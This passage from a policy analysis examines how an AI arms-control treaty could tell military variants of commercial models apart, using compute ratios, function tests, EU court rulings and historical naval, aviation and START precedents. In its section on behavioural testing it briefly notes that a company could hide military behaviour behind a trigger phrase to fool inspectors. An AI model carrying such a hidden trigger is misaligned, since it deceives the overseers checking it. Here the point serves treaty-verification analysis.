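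The result of a ratio test now depends heavily on which copy of the model the company starts from. Suppose the company in the example normally spends half as much compute on post-training as on pre-training. It could make the army's version by briefly fine-tuning the finished commercial model, which would add 0.0025 percent or less to that model's training compute. Or it could go back to the copy it saved after pre-training and repeat all of post-training with military tasks mixed in. That would add 50 percent to the saved copy's training compute, so the variant would count as new. The two variants might behave almost identically. Anthropic could have made Claude Gov either way.

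The size of the base figure is also debatable. If it includes the commercial model's own post-training, then the more reinforcement learning the developer does, the more compute a modifier must add to reach one third. For models in the highest risk class, the Commission counts pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

The six-times formula works less well for reinforcement learning. A model may generate ten answers for every one used in training, and each generated token takes about two operations per active parameter. In the example, generating 10 billion tokens would take 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, and training on the best 1 billion would take another 1.2 × 10²¹. The formula would miss more than three quarters of the total. Under the Commission's rules for the highest risk class, a developer has to count the compute behind discarded synthetic data unless the data is public. *Keep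 the Future Human* (2023), a proposal to cap the compute behind the largest models, would not count models that are trained and then discarded. A treaty would have to settle what to count before two governments could compare their figures.

Drafters could plan to raise the limits as methods change, but regulators may be slow to do so. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update a different compute threshold, for its highest risk class. The Commission had not committed to doing so, although tens of models were expected to pass that threshold within months.

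### Splitting and padding

A company that wanted to stay under a limit could divide its training into small steps. If a treaty compared each new version only with the one immediately before it, the company could add 30 percent more compute three times in a row without reaching a one-third limit. The final variant would have used 2.2 times as much training compute as the base model. Absolute limits have the same weakness if they apply to each run separately. The definitions in Scher and colleagues' draft set a limit for a "post-training run" but do not specify when several runs count as one. A developer could try to split a large project into runs below 10²² FLOP, none of which would need approval.

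Keeping a running total of compute from the original base model would remove any advantage in splitting up the extra training. *Keep the Future Human* has such a rule. It counts a fine-tuned model's compute as the base model's compute plus whatever the developer used for fine-tuning and preparing the data. But if the treaty's limit applies to that combined total, as it does there, every variant of a base model above the limit also exceeds it, so the rule gives the same result as a lineage test for those models.

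Distillation is harder to deal with. A company could do most of the military training on a separate teacher model, then train the army's variant on the teacher's answers. The Commission would count the compute used to produce those answers if the answers were not public, but not the compute used to train the teacher.

A treaty that exempted new military models would give companies the opposite incentive. They could push a variant over the limit with useless training, for example by running the same text through the model repeatedly with adjustments too small to matter. In the worked example, adding one third to the training would take about 9 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips at half their top speed. At $2 an hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for similar chips, that is about $18 million. A company with a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million might well pay that to avoid inspections.

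Drafters could forbid padding training with wasted compute, but inspectors would then have to judge whether the training had a real purpose, which would require seeing the army's data and goals. A simpler rule would let extra compute add inspections but never remove any, so nobody would gain by wasting it. The US export rule worked roughly like this for foreign-made weights. Such a treaty could still use the compute test to select heavily retrained variants for a second inspection, but not to grant a military exemption.

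### Checking a declaration

The Commission accepts two ways of estimating compute, and inspectors could use one to check the other. The first calculates the number of operations from the model's design and data, as in the formula above. The second multiplies the number of chips, the hours they ran, their top speed and the average share of that speed they reached. In the worked example, 10,000 H100 chips at half speed would need about 37 days to add one third to the original model's compute. If a company declared training on 13 trillion tokens but its chips had run for only a week, the two estimates would not match.

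Neither estimate is exact, and the Commission allows an error of 30 percent. If the declared figure for the base model in the example were wrong by that much, one third of the true figure could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This would cause disputes over variants near the limit, but not over a variant at 0.0025 percent.

Inspectors could also ask for evidence from the run itself. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, developers would have to hand over saved copies of the model on request, both during training and at the end. An inspector who has two successive copies, plus the code and data, can repeat part of the run and check whether it produces the same weights. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, three include repeating declared work like this, and four include cryptographic proofs that a particular run took place. Repeating a run provides strong evidence,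 but for a government variant it means giving an inspector the army's documents. Cryptographic proofs might eventually make that unnecessary.

Cameras, power meters and measurements of network traffic reveal much less about the data, but they are good at showing the most training a company could have done. If 512 H100 chips ran for 30 days, they cannot have performed more than about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 2.7 percent of the base compute in the example. An inspector could therefore confirm that training at that site had not reached one third of the base compute, without knowing what the training was about. The instruments would not show whether a larger run was useful, or which model the chips were training.

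This assumes that the inspectors know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as the limit falls. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A secret run that added one third would need a site of about that size for more than a month. Sixteen H100s could do the arithmetic for the billion-token fine-tuning run in less than two days, although holding a model that large in memory would take more chips. An army could do that training in an ordinary building after the inspectors had left, and the inspectors would probably find out only if they were later allowed to compare the weights.

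## Can the line be drawn by what a variant is for?

A function test would decide a variant's status by what the company trained it to do, such as pick targets or book flights. Inspectors can't learn this by counting training operations, which shows only how much the company has retrained an army's copy. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention already exempt military activity on roughly this basis. However, a model may be called "for" the army because of who uses it, what they do with it, what the company meant to build, or what features it has, and these criteria can give different answers about the same model.

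### User, use, intent and design

A user test classifies a variant by who has it. Inspectors could usually prove this from contracts, invoices and lists of accounts, but the results can be odd. An ordinary chatbot would count as military if an army dentist used it to write appointment reminders, but the same chatbot might count as civilian if a private contractor used it to choose targets for the army.

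A use test classifies a variant by what people do with it. The best evidence would be logs of what users typed and what the model answered, backed up by written orders and interviews with staff. The armed forces hold most of this evidence. Anthropic could not supply it for Claude Gov because it cannot see the prompts.

An intent test depends on what the company meant to make. Inspectors would read documents from the model's development, such as contracts, design notes and sales material. Anthropic, for example, announced Claude Gov as "built exclusively for U.S. national security customers". But companies write most of these documents themselves, and they would choose their words carefully once the wording affected inspections.

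A design test depends on the model's features. Inspectors could study the training data, compare the variant's weights with the base model's, or give both models the same tasks. They would rely less on the company's word but need much more access. Somebody would also have to decide which features are military.

| Case | User | Use | Intent | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A soldier fills in travel forms with an unchanged commercial model | Military | Civilian | Civilian | Civilian |
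| The soldier ranks targets with the same model | Military | Military | Civilian | Civilian |
| The soldier fills in travel forms with a copy retrained on army documents | Military | Civilian | Military | Possibly military |
| A bank buys the retrained copy to detect fraud | Civilian | Civilian | Military | Possibly military |

If a treaty exempted models "for military purposes" without defining the phrase, a government could call a model military or civilian, whichever suited it. European judges have heard cases in which governments did something similar with helicopters and laboratory equipment.

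### Helicopters and a turntable

EU law normally requires public bodies to let companies compete for large contracts, but it exempts arms, munitions and war materials. A government that wants to favour a particular supplier therefore gains by describing its purchase as military. An AI treaty with a military exemption would create much the same incentive, so the rulings on the EU exemption are the closest case law available.

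Italy had long bought Agusta and Agusta Bell helicopters directly from the manufacturer for its fire brigades, coastguard, state police, forestry corps and Carabinieri, a police force with military status. The European Commission took Italy to court, and Italy replied that the helicopters were dual-use, meaning suitable for both civilian and military purposes. The European Court of Justice rejected that defence in *Commission of the European Communities v Italian Republic* (2008). The exemption from the normal purchasing rules covers only products "intended for specifically military purposes", and Italy had admitted that the helicopters were certainly for civilian use and only possibly for military use. The Court added that the normal rules apply even to a military corps if it buys helicopters for civilian work.

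The Court also held that a state that relies on such an exemption has to prove that it applies. Italy had argued that competitive bidding would expose confidential information about how Agusta made the helicopters. The judges replied that a government can impose a duty of confidentiality on bidders, and that Italy had not shown why this would fail. By the same reasoning, a government that kept treaty inspectors out of a data centre would have to explain why confidentiality rules for inspectors could not protect its secrets. It might well succeed, since intelligence files are more sensitive than helicopter designs.

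The helicopter case left open what happens when the military purpose is certain but the product is ordinary. The European Court of Justice considered such a product in *Insinööritoimisto InsTiimi Oy* (2012). The Finnish Defence Forces' Technical Research Centre had bought a tiltable turntable, which holds and turns equipment during electromagnetic measurements, without following the EU's tendering procedures. An engineering firm, InsTiimi, challenged the purchase. The Centre wanted the turntable for specifically military purposes, but the turntable had largely similar civilian uses.

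According to *European Court of Justice Mandates Broader Use of Competitive Tendering* (Teare, Nelson and Campos, 2012), the Court allowed the exemption only on two conditions. First, the equipment must have been specially designed and developed for military use, or substantially modified for it. Second, the purchase must involve an essential security interest that the government could not protect within a competitive procedure. Under the ruling, the equipment must also qualify by its "intrinsic characteristics", so the buyer's plans alone are not enough. The Court left it to the Finnish court to decide whether the turntable qualified.

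Under this reasoning, an army that planned air strikes with an unchanged commercial model would be using a civilian product for a military purpose. But a company could turn a variant of a civilian model into a military product by modifying it substantially.

The Court did not say how much modification is substantial. The EU's *List of Defence-related Products* (2019) is more specific about ground vehicles. It defines modification for military use as a structural, electrical or mechanical change involving at least one component specially designed for military use, such as bullet-proof tyre casings or armour around the fuel tank. The kind of change therefore matters more than its size. This approach would suit AI models in one respect, because a little fine-tuning can change behaviour a great deal. But it would also mean that adding one minor component designed for military use could make a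 model count as military.

According to *Guide specially designed for military use* (2022), a European guide published by the French Ministry of Armed Forces, an item that a buyer chooses from an uncontrolled product line is not specially designed for military use, even if it meets military standards when tested. The Pentagon would therefore not make a commercial model military by testing and approving it.

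### Claude Gov under the turntable test

No European court has considered Claude Gov, but a judge could apply the turntable ruling to each of its advertised features. The judge would ask whether civilians have much the same use for the feature and, if not, whether the company built it into the product.

| Advertised feature | Similar civilian uses | Specially designed for military use? |
|---|---|---|
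| Refuses less when handling classified information | Very few | Plausibly, if Anthropic trained the change into the weights |
| Understands intelligence and defence documents better | Some, among contractors and researchers | Plausibly, if it learned from material with no civilian equivalent |
| Handles languages and dialects important to national security better | Translation, broadcasting, aid work | Probably not |
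| Interprets complex cybersecurity data better | Network defence at banks and telephone companies | Probably not |

The reduced refusals are the best evidence of military design, since few people outside government and its contractors work with classified files. They may also be the smallest technical change. If Anthropic achieved them with a system prompt, they are a characteristic of the deployed system, and the model's weights could be the same ones a bank uses.

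Claude Gov's understanding of defence documents is harder to classify. Companies routinely adapt models to read medical records or legal contracts, and nobody would call the result a different kind of product. A judge might see the defence version as another such adaptation, unless its training had given it knowledge that only armed forces could use.

Anthropic's phrase "national security customers" also poses a difficulty because it covers intelligence agencies as well as armed forces. The company lists strategic planning and threat assessment among the possible uses. An agency that assessed the threat from domestic extremists would have a security purpose but hardly a military one.

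A government would probably fail to prove from the public evidence that Claude Gov is a military product under the turntable ruling. It might succeed if it produced the training records. An army would have no case that a commercial model with unchanged weights and instructions is a military product.

### "Specially designed" and "commercial" in American law

American export officials also use the phrase "specially designed" but define it in more detail. The State Department's definition for military goods, in eCFR's *Specially designed*, starts broadly. It covers any product that, as a result of development, has properties "peculiarly responsible" for a level of performance or a function on the US list of military goods. It also covers software for use in or with a listed military item.

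Several releases then narrow the catch. Software is not specially designed if it has the same function and performance as software used in an unlisted product already in production. It is also released if its developers knew that both listed and unlisted products would use it, or if they made it for general purposes with no particular product in mind. To rely on what the developers knew, a company needs documents from the period of development, such as marketing plans or contracts, rather than an explanation written afterwards.

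The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies an almost identical definition to its export list. BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) gives the example of a fuel pump from a civilian aircraft. The pump is still equivalent to the civilian one if an engineer reshapes it only to fit a military aircraft, but not if the engineer also uses stronger materials so that it pumps at higher pressure. By analogy, moving a commercial model onto an army's network would change only its fit, while retraining it to read intelligence reports better would change its performance.

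A product that merely could serve a military purpose is a different case. BIS's *"Specially Designed" Decision Tool* discusses equipment that sets off explosives by an electrical signal. A garage door opener could send such a signal, but it lacks the range and advanced encoding that detonation equipment needs, so it is not specially designed for the task. A general model that could help plan an ambush is similar. The comparison weakens as the model improves, because a very capable commercial model may perform the military task as well as anything built for it.

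Under the release for products developed for both markets, the shared training run would not count as military, because the company knew that banks as well as the army would buy the model. If the development documents show plans for both markets, BIS also disregards who used a product first and which customers bought most of it, so the company could not shield its run by arranging for the army to place the first order.

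However, a treaty would have to reverse the burden of proof, because a company that preferred military status to inspection might discard its old marketing plans for civilian customers. Drafters could copy the release but require whoever claims the exemption to prove that the developers had no civilian market in mind.

American procurement law is more generous to products that a company has adapted for the government. Agencies can buy "commercial products" under simpler terms. Under govinfo's *Title 41—Public Contracts*, a product remains commercial after changes of a type customarily available in the marketplace, or after minor changes made to meet federal requirements. The Defense Contract Management Agency's *Commercial Product and Service Definition* defines a change as minor if it does not significantly alter the product's "nongovernmental function or essential physical characteristics".

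Under an older version of the regulation, reproduced in Ward & Berry's *FAR Part 12*, officials had to consider the value and size of the modification compared with the final product. They could use percentages as guideposts but not as conclusive evidence. A treaty could use a compute ratio in the same limited way.

Many government variants would probably pass this test. AI companies already fine-tune models for business customers, so fine-tuning one for an army may be a customary type of change. The training presumably leaves the model's general abilities, which are its nongovernmental function, largely intact. American officials could therefore reasonably treat the same variant as commercial when they buy it and as specially designed when the company wants to export it. The two definitions serve different purposes, and a treaty drafter who borrowed one could not assume that it agreed with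 the other.

### Reviewing weapons and defining chemical weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, raises a similar problem. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but it reviews new weapons under its own policy.

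The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2006 guidance on these reviews recommends that states review weapons they buy off the shelf as well as those they develop themselves. It also recommends that they review an existing weapon if a modification alters its function, and repeat the review if a weapon is modified after it has passed. An army's lawyers would therefore have good reason to examine a commercial model that officers wanted to connect to a targeting system, even if the company had changed none of its weights. A chatbot that filled in travel forms would not need a review, because it is not a weapon, means or method of warfare.

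Treaty drafters could usefully copy the idea that a change of function requires a new review, but they could not rely on the reviews themselves. Each state carries out its own, so a government would be deciding whether its own system was military. Few states publish the results, and the protocol provides no inspectors to check them.

Among treaties, the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention comes closest to defining a weapon by its purpose. Many toxic chemicals have peaceful uses. Water companies disinfect water with chlorine, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War. The convention therefore treats every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and the "types and quantities" are consistent with that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion.

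The convention forbids one purpose, which is harming people with poison, but permits other military ones. An army may keep toxic rocket fuel because it does not use the fuel as a poison, and a defence laboratory may make small amounts of nerve agent to test gas masks.

Chemical weapons inspectors can check a stated purpose without knowing anyone's intentions, by comparing it with the quantity of the chemical held. A laboratory that tests masks does not need 50 tonnes of nerve agent. There is no equally good check for AI models, because the same weights could serve a travel office or a bombing campaign, and the file would be the same size in both cases. The computing power an army devotes to running the model might be a rough substitute, but a large bureaucracy could also use a great deal of it on paperwork.

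A more important difference is that the Chemical Weapons Convention does not exempt a plant from inspection because its purpose is permitted. Plants that make certain listed chemicals for industry have to declare them and accept inspections above set amounts, and inspectors also visit the laboratories that make nerve agents for protective research. The convention uses purpose to decide what is lawful, but it bases inspections on the chemicals and their quantities. A treaty that exempted AI systems from inspection because of their military purpose would be using purpose to decide what is inspected, and the convention's record offers little reassurance that this could work.

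### The case for a function test

The best argument for a function test is that it fits the reason for a military exemption. States want to keep foreign inspectors away from their war plans, their intelligence and the weaknesses of their weapons, but most of what a defence ministry does with AI doesn't involve those secrets. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil to more than 3 million people, and many of them presumably need help with emails, budgets and training slides. Under a test based on use or design, this office software could still count as civilian.

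A rival government is likely to care more about a system that helps choose targets than about one that writes job advertisements. A lineage test could not separate the two if they shared a base model, and a compute test could do so only if the company had retrained one much more than the other. A purpose test would also be familiar to officials, who have long asked what a product is for when they buy equipment, license exports or review weapons.

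### One model, many functions

The main objection is that these models have no single function. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) compares them with older systems built for one task, such as scoring loan applications. Developers usually have to rebuild those systems for a new task, but they can adapt a general-purpose model by fine-tuning or prompting. The adapted model is still general-purpose because it keeps the internal representation of language that lets it perform many tasks.

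A copy retrained on army documents can therefore still fill in travel forms. An officer might ask it to book a flight in the morning and use the same window to compare possible targets in the afternoon. Comparing weights or counting training compute would not reveal this change in function, because both would be the same for the two tasks.

Supporters of a function test can reply that the treaty should classify each deployment separately. Wang and colleagues themselves recommend that regulators address use cases and impacts rather than technical specifications. A ministry could register the travel office's system as civilian and the targeting cell's as military even if both used the same model weights. Inspectors could often check this without reading prompts, because network diagrams would show whether a system receives live drone video and sends coordinates to artillery units, which a travel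 tool would not do.

That reply works well for specialised systems but not for a general chat window open to the whole ministry. The drafters would need a rule for mixed deployments, and the safest is the EU's, which exempts only systems with exclusively military purposes. A ministry that wanted an exemption for its targeting work would then have to move that work to a separate system, which it already has security reasons to do.

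Governments could still change how they use a system faster than inspectors could check. A treaty could require a government to report when it gives a system a new military task, much as the Red Cross recommends in its guidance that a weapon be reviewed again when its function changes. In a war, an army would probably not wait for approval. This would be a serious gap in a treaty that limits use, but it matters less in one that limits training, since giving a system a new task does not in itself involve more training.

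A treaty that limits training has a different problem, because the company finishes the largest run before anyone deploys the model. As Wang and colleagues point out, the builders of a base model may not know how others will later fine-tune it or why. If models were classified by deployment, inspectors would learn too late whether they could watch that run. They would have to rely on the company's intentions instead. The American release for products developed for both civilian and military markets would offer a sensible rule, under which a run meant to serve any civilian customers would count as civilian.

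If an army ordered an enormous training run solely for its own use, a function test would correctly classify the run as military, and the treaty would then exempt what might be the most dangerous run in the world. No refinement of the test would prevent this, so the drafters would have to narrow the exemption, for instance by applying it only to deployed systems.

The arguments of Wang and colleagues also fit some treaties better than others. Wang and colleagues are concerned with harms that depend on the application, such as discrimination in hiring or false statements in legal documents, and they object that compute and model size predict such harms poorly. If governments instead fear what anybody could do with a very capable model, the danger comes from the model's generality, and governments have less reason to wait until they know what it is for.

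### Could tests of behaviour show design intent?

Inspectors who distrusted a company's documents could look at how the variant behaves for signs of what the company intended it for. Refusals are the obvious place to start, because Anthropic advertises that its government models differ from its commercial ones in their refusals.

Inspectors would send the same prompts to the base model and the variant. Some prompts would concern military work, such as summarising a document with a secrecy marking or comparing sites for an air strike. Others would be equally sensitive but civilian, such as a health official's questions about a dangerous virus. The inspectors would then calculate how much further refusals had fallen on the military prompts:

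extra military change = (fall in refusals on military prompts) − (fall in refusals on civilian prompts)

Suppose the base model refuses 60 percent of the military prompts and 55 percent of the civilian ones. If the variant refuses 10 percent and 53 percent, its refusal rate has fallen by 48 percentage points more on military prompts than on civilian ones, which would be strong evidence that somebody had adapted it for military work. If the variant refuses 10 percent and 8 percent, the difference is only 3 points, and the company has loosened the model generally, which a public health agency might also want. With 1,000 prompts of each kind, chance alone would rarely move either refusal rate by more than about 4 points.

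The inspectors would have to run both models with the same system prompt and without outside filters, so that any difference came from the weights. They could also compare abilities, for example by checking whether the variant had improved more on intelligence reports than on equally difficult business reports. They would learn little from better performance in a dialect, because a court would probably discount it.

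Finding no difference would be hard to interpret. A company could hide military behaviour behind a trigger phrase, as Betley and colleagues did with hostile answers. The inspectors might also write unconvincing prompts, because the real documents are secret.

Under a military exemption, a company would have reasons to make a variant behave very differently from its base model, and a little fine-tuning would be enough. A large difference would therefore be weaker evidence of military design than if the company had reasons to hide it. Inspectors could safely reject a claim of military design if the variant behaved exactly like its base model, but they could safely accept a claim based on fewer refusals only if contracts and training records from the time showed that an army had asked for the change and had a use for it.

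## How did earlier treaties treat civilian equipment adapted for war?

Long before governments bought AI models, they had to decide when civilian equipment became military. Navies armed passenger liners in wartime, and many airlines flew former warplanes after the First World War. Finke surveys the Washington Naval Treaty and START as precedents for how an AI agreement might end. Diplomats can also learn from how these and other treaties classified ships and aircraft.

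### Changing status without changing shape

During the Franco-German war of 1870, the King of Prussia invited the owners of private German ships to join a volunteer navy. According to the introduction to an online edition of *Hague Convention (VII) on Conversion of Merchant Ships, 1907* (1907), this raised the question of whether he was bringing back privateering, the licensing of private ships to attack an enemy's trade. States had renounced the practice in the Declaration of Paris.

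In 1907, *Hague Convention VII relating to the Conversion of Merchant Ships into War-Ships* set the conditions for treating a converted merchant ship as a warship. The ship had a warship's rights and duties only if the state whose flag it flew controlled it directly. It had to carry the external marks of that state's warships, its commander had to be a commissioned officer on the navy's list of officers, and its crew had to be under military discipline. The government also had to add the ship to its list of warships "as soon as possible".

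None of these conditions concerned the ship's hull, engines or guns, so a liner could become a warship without structural changes. Heavy armament also did not entitle a ship under a private captain to a warship's rights.

The negotiators could not agree on whether a state could convert a merchant ship into a warship on the high seas, so they left the question out. In August 1914 the German liner Cap Trafalgar took guns and naval crew from a gunboat off the Brazilian island of Trindade and set out to hunt British merchant ships. Britain used leeway in the rule on external marks. Its Q-ships, naval vessels disguised as tramp steamers, hid their guns and raised the naval flag only when a German submarine was close.

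The Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on international civil aviation, similarly classifies aircraft by their use. The convention applies only to civil aircraft. Under Article 3, aircraft "used in military, customs and police services" are state aircraft, whatever their design, and may not fly over or land in another country without its permission. An airliner carrying tourists is therefore a civil aircraft, but it becomes a state aircraft if an air force uses it to move troops on its next flight.

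The Chicago Convention does not define military service, so officials have to consider who operates a flight, who is on board and why. Council of Europe investigators reported that in the 2000s the CIA moved prisoners through Europe on privately owned jets that flew as civil aircraft, which nobody could have discovered by examining the jets' design.

A rule based on command or use works fairly well for deciding how to treat a ship at sea or an aircraft in flight. But neither convention limits how many ships or aircraft a country builds, so they offer little guidance for a treaty that restricts AI training.

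### Preparing merchant ships for war

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited warship construction. The United States and Britain could each replace their battleships and battlecruisers up to a total of 525,000 tons, and Japan up to 315,000. Most other warships could not exceed 10,000 tons each. Merchant ships had no limit, so a navy that had used up its allowance could have paid for large, fast liners built to have guns added later.

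Article XIV of the Washington Naval Treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), banned peacetime preparations in merchant ships for installing weapons "for the purpose of converting such ships into vessels of war". The one exception let shipbuilders strengthen decks to carry guns of up to 6 inches in calibre, so a liner could be prepared to serve only as a lightly armed cruiser.

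The rules for conversion in the other direction were stricter. A navy that gave up a battleship had six months to make it incapable of fighting. It had to remove or destroy the guns, ammunition, torpedoes, radio and fire-control instruments, and either all the side armour or the main engines. The navy then normally had to sink the ship or break it up within eighteen months.

The Washington treaty had no inspectors, and the words "for the purpose of" gave shipowners an easy defence, since they could say that a ship's speed was for its passengers. Article XIV also covered only merchant ships, so it did not apply to the submarine tenders that the Japanese navy built in the 1930s and designed for quick conversion into aircraft carriers. After Japan left the treaty at the end of 1936, the navy helped pay for two fast liners that were also meant to be converted into carriers. Both entered service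 as carriers in 1942, after more than a year of conversion work.

### German aircraft after the First World War

The Treaty of Versailles banned German military aviation but allowed civil aviation, a distinction the Allies did not trust. According to records published by the U.S. State Department, one speaker at the 1919 peace conference warned that Germany was creating a "strong offensive force" under the guise of heavily subsidised civil flying.

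After the First World War, the Allies at first classified German aircraft by their origin rather than their current use. Vocke (1981), in *Zulassung und Kennzeichnung der deutschen Zivilflugzeuge 1914-1934*, a history of German aircraft registration, reports that the Allied control commission demanded every aircraft built under a military contract, even if an airline now owned it. The airlines had almost nothing else to fly, so the commission released 145 former military aircraft and had each one marked with a star. A Bavarian company that had failed to get its aircraft released rebuilt one as an eight-passenger airliner. The commission saw it on a test flight, destroyed it and closed the company.

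Vocke writes that when an approved aircraft crashed, several companies cut out the parts with the stamps and stars that proved its approval and built them into better aircraft of the same type. Others parked their approved aircraft outside during inspections and hid newer ones next door.

In May 1921 the Allies threatened to occupy the Ruhr and forced Germany to accept whatever definition of a military aircraft they later chose. They announced the definition in April 1922, and it took effect on 5 May, when a general ban on building aircraft ended. *German Air Traffic*, a newspaper report from that July, lists most of the conditions in the definition. An aircraft that met any one of them was military, and Germany could not have it.

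| Feature | Condition |
|---|---|
| Speed | Could fly at 170 km/h |
| Altitude | Could climb to 4,000 metres |
| Load | Could carry more than 600 kilograms |
| Fuel | Carried more than a set maximum |
| Control | Could fly without a pilot |
| Fittings | Lent itself to military equipment |
| Airship volume | Over 30,000 cubic metres (rigid), 25,000 (semi-rigid) or 20,000 (non-rigid) |

Vocke describes tight limits on engine power as the core of the rules. Manufacturers had to send an Allied committee a description of each new aircraft before they started building it. They also had to declare their factories, and Germany had to register its aircraft and pilots.

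Officials could check most of these limits without asking what an aircraft was for, but the limits also covered ordinary airliners. Eight passengers without luggage weigh about 600 kilograms, so almost any larger airliner counted as military. In September 1920, the Zeppelin works at Staaken finished an all-metal airliner, the E 4/20, which could carry 12 to 18 passengers and fly at more than 200 km/h. The Allies ordered its destruction, and the company scrapped it in November 1922. Vocke notes that the best fighters of 1920 were hardly faster, so the Allies had some reason to worry. The Allies also applied the limits to old aircraft they had already released, including six that a government surveying office used for aerial photography.

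Britain applied a different test to its own aircraft. According to Hansard (1923), the record of debates in Parliament, a British aircraft entering Germany counted as civil if its makers had designed it for commercial use only and it was not of a military type. A German aircraft had to meet the Allied limits. The E 4/20 would probably have counted as civil if a British company had built it.

*German Aircraft*, another newspaper report from July 1922, gives the objections of the director of the German manufacturers' association. He argued that no sharp distinction between military and civil aircraft yet existed, and that the limits on power were dangerous because a pilot needs about a third of the engine's power in reserve for bad weather. He was defending his members' business, but the two kinds of aircraft did overlap. In 1920 the German army, which had no aircraft of its own, borrowed airliners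 for courier and observation flights and regularly received lists of their locations.

German manufacturers avoided the limits mainly by going abroad, with German government money. Junkers set up production in Russia and Sweden, Dornier in Switzerland and Italy, and Heinkel in Sweden. The Allies had promised to update the limits every two years, but they made no update in 1924 and changed very little in 1925. By then, German airliners that broke the limits were flying inside Germany under Swedish, Swiss or Italian registration.

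Germany and five Allied powers agreed to end the performance limits in May 1926. Vocke gives the date as 21 May, while the British record of the *Protocol constituting an Agreement for the application of Article 198* (1926) gives 7 May. Military aircraft remained illegal, and Germany's new regulations defined them by their equipment. According to *German Holds Control of Air*, a newspaper report probably from that summer, the regulations banned armour, weapon mountings and remote control. These rules restricted airlines less than the performance limits had, but they were easier to evade. According to ADL, a German association of aviation historians, the authorities gave civil registration numbers to genuine military types in the register's last years, before 1934, and usually kept those numbers out of print.

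The 1922 limits held back the performance of German civil aircraft for about four years but did less to reduce their number. Junkers built 9 aircraft in 1922, 79 in 1923 and 90 in 1924, according to figures collected by the Japanese historian Nagamine (永岑). The company could therefore keep its engineers and factories busy while the limits were in force.

### Versions of one bomber

In the 1970s, American and Soviet negotiators had to deal with large aircraft that each side flew in several versions, only some of which could drop nuclear bombs.

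The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), known as SALT II, limited each side to a total of 2,400 long-range missile launchers, heavy bombers and certain air-launched missiles, falling to 2,250 in 1981. The treaty listed types of heavy bomber, and every aircraft of a listed type counted towards the total, regardless of its use, unless it had "functionally related observable differences" from the bomber. These were visible features indicating that the aircraft could not perform a heavy bomber's mission. The other side had to be able to check them by "national technical means", chiefly satellites.

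For example, the Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev bombers as tankers, to refuel other aircraft in flight. Because the Myasishchev was a listed type, all 31 counted under the basic rule. They left room for 31 fewer missile launchers or other bombers under the limit of 2,250.

To avoid that, the Soviet Union had to make a functional change to the tankers that satellites could see. A white stripe along the fuselage would not be enough because it wouldn't stop anyone from loading bombs, and neither would removing the bomb racks, because satellites couldn't see the change. Covering the bomb bay with a solid panel might satisfy both conditions. The Soviet Union promised to make suitable changes to all 31 aircraft within six months of the treaty taking effect. Neither country ratified SALT II, so the six months never began, although both kept to its terms until 1986, according to the Center for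 Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

Some aircraft did not fit the rule, so the negotiators dealt with them by name. The Tupolev-142, a submarine hunter, was closely related to the Tupolev-95 bomber. The two sides declared it a different type, exempted it from the rule about observable differences and added that this set no precedent. They disagreed about a smaller Soviet bomber, the Backfire. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, confirmed that his country would build no more than 30 a year, and President Carter signed the treaty on that understanding.

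START I, signed in 1991, gave each side more access to the other's aircraft. According to *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, an official American commentary, versions that had to be distinguishable still needed functional differences, but these could now be inside the aircraft if inspectors could see them and the owner also added an external difference. The owner chose the features and showed them to the other side at an exhibition. If the other side found them unconvincing, it could complain to a joint commission.

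Under START I, a heavy bomber converted into a tanker could be reclassified as a "former heavy bomber" if it had no bombs or air-to-surface missiles and the conversion met the treaty's requirements. An American bomber that could launch long-range nuclear cruise missiles normally counted as ten warheads, while one that carried only other nuclear weapons counted as one. The United States had to declare the number, type, variant and air base of some of its cruise missile carriers. Under New START, the 2010 successor, every heavy bomber had a unique identification number, Inside Defense reported.

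Under START I, an altered missile counted as a new type if its launch weight or length changed by 10 percent or the diameter of its first stage changed by 5 percent, so a government could not make a small alteration and call the result new.

START I also raised a question about a civilian rocket, the American Pegasus, which drops from an aircraft and carries satellites into orbit. The treaty banned air-launched ballistic missiles with a range of more than 600 kilometres, and Pegasus is technically close to one. In January 1991 the United States told the Soviet negotiators that Pegasus did not meet the treaty's definition of a ballistic missile, and they accepted this. The exemption depended on how the United States used the rocket, because if a country tested or deployed one ballistic missile to deliver a weapon, the treaty counted every missile of that type as a weapon.

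The United States shaped one treaty definition around a missile it already had. A cruise missile counted as air-launched only if a country had tested its type from an aircraft, or deployed it on a bomber, after 31 December 1986. The United States chose that date because it had tested its ship-launched Tomahawk from an aircraft before then.

### The old rules as tests for AI models

Several of these rules combine elements of the lineage, compute and function tests. For each rule, the table lists the test it matches most closely and a rough equivalent for AI.

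| Rule | Closest test | Equivalent for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Hague Convention VII | Function, by user | A model is military if an army controls it and has declared it |
| Chicago Convention, Article 3 | Function, by use | Status can change with each deployment |
| Washington treaty, Article XIV | Compute and function | A company may adapt a civilian model for war only up to a stated limit |
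| Allied commission, 1920 | Lineage | Every copy of a model built for an army is military |
| Allied limits, 1922 | Compute, with an absolute limit | A model above a set level is military, whatever its purpose |
| SALT II and START I | Lineage, with an exit rule | A variant keeps its base model's status until its owner shows a relevant difference |

The Allied limits of 1922 fit least well. Like an absolute compute limit, they set fixed numbers, but those numbers described what the finished aircraft could do rather than how much work had gone into changing it. They are closer to the capability limits that Finke considers and thinks nobody can yet define. The Allies could define theirs because a stopwatch and scales were enough to check speed and load.

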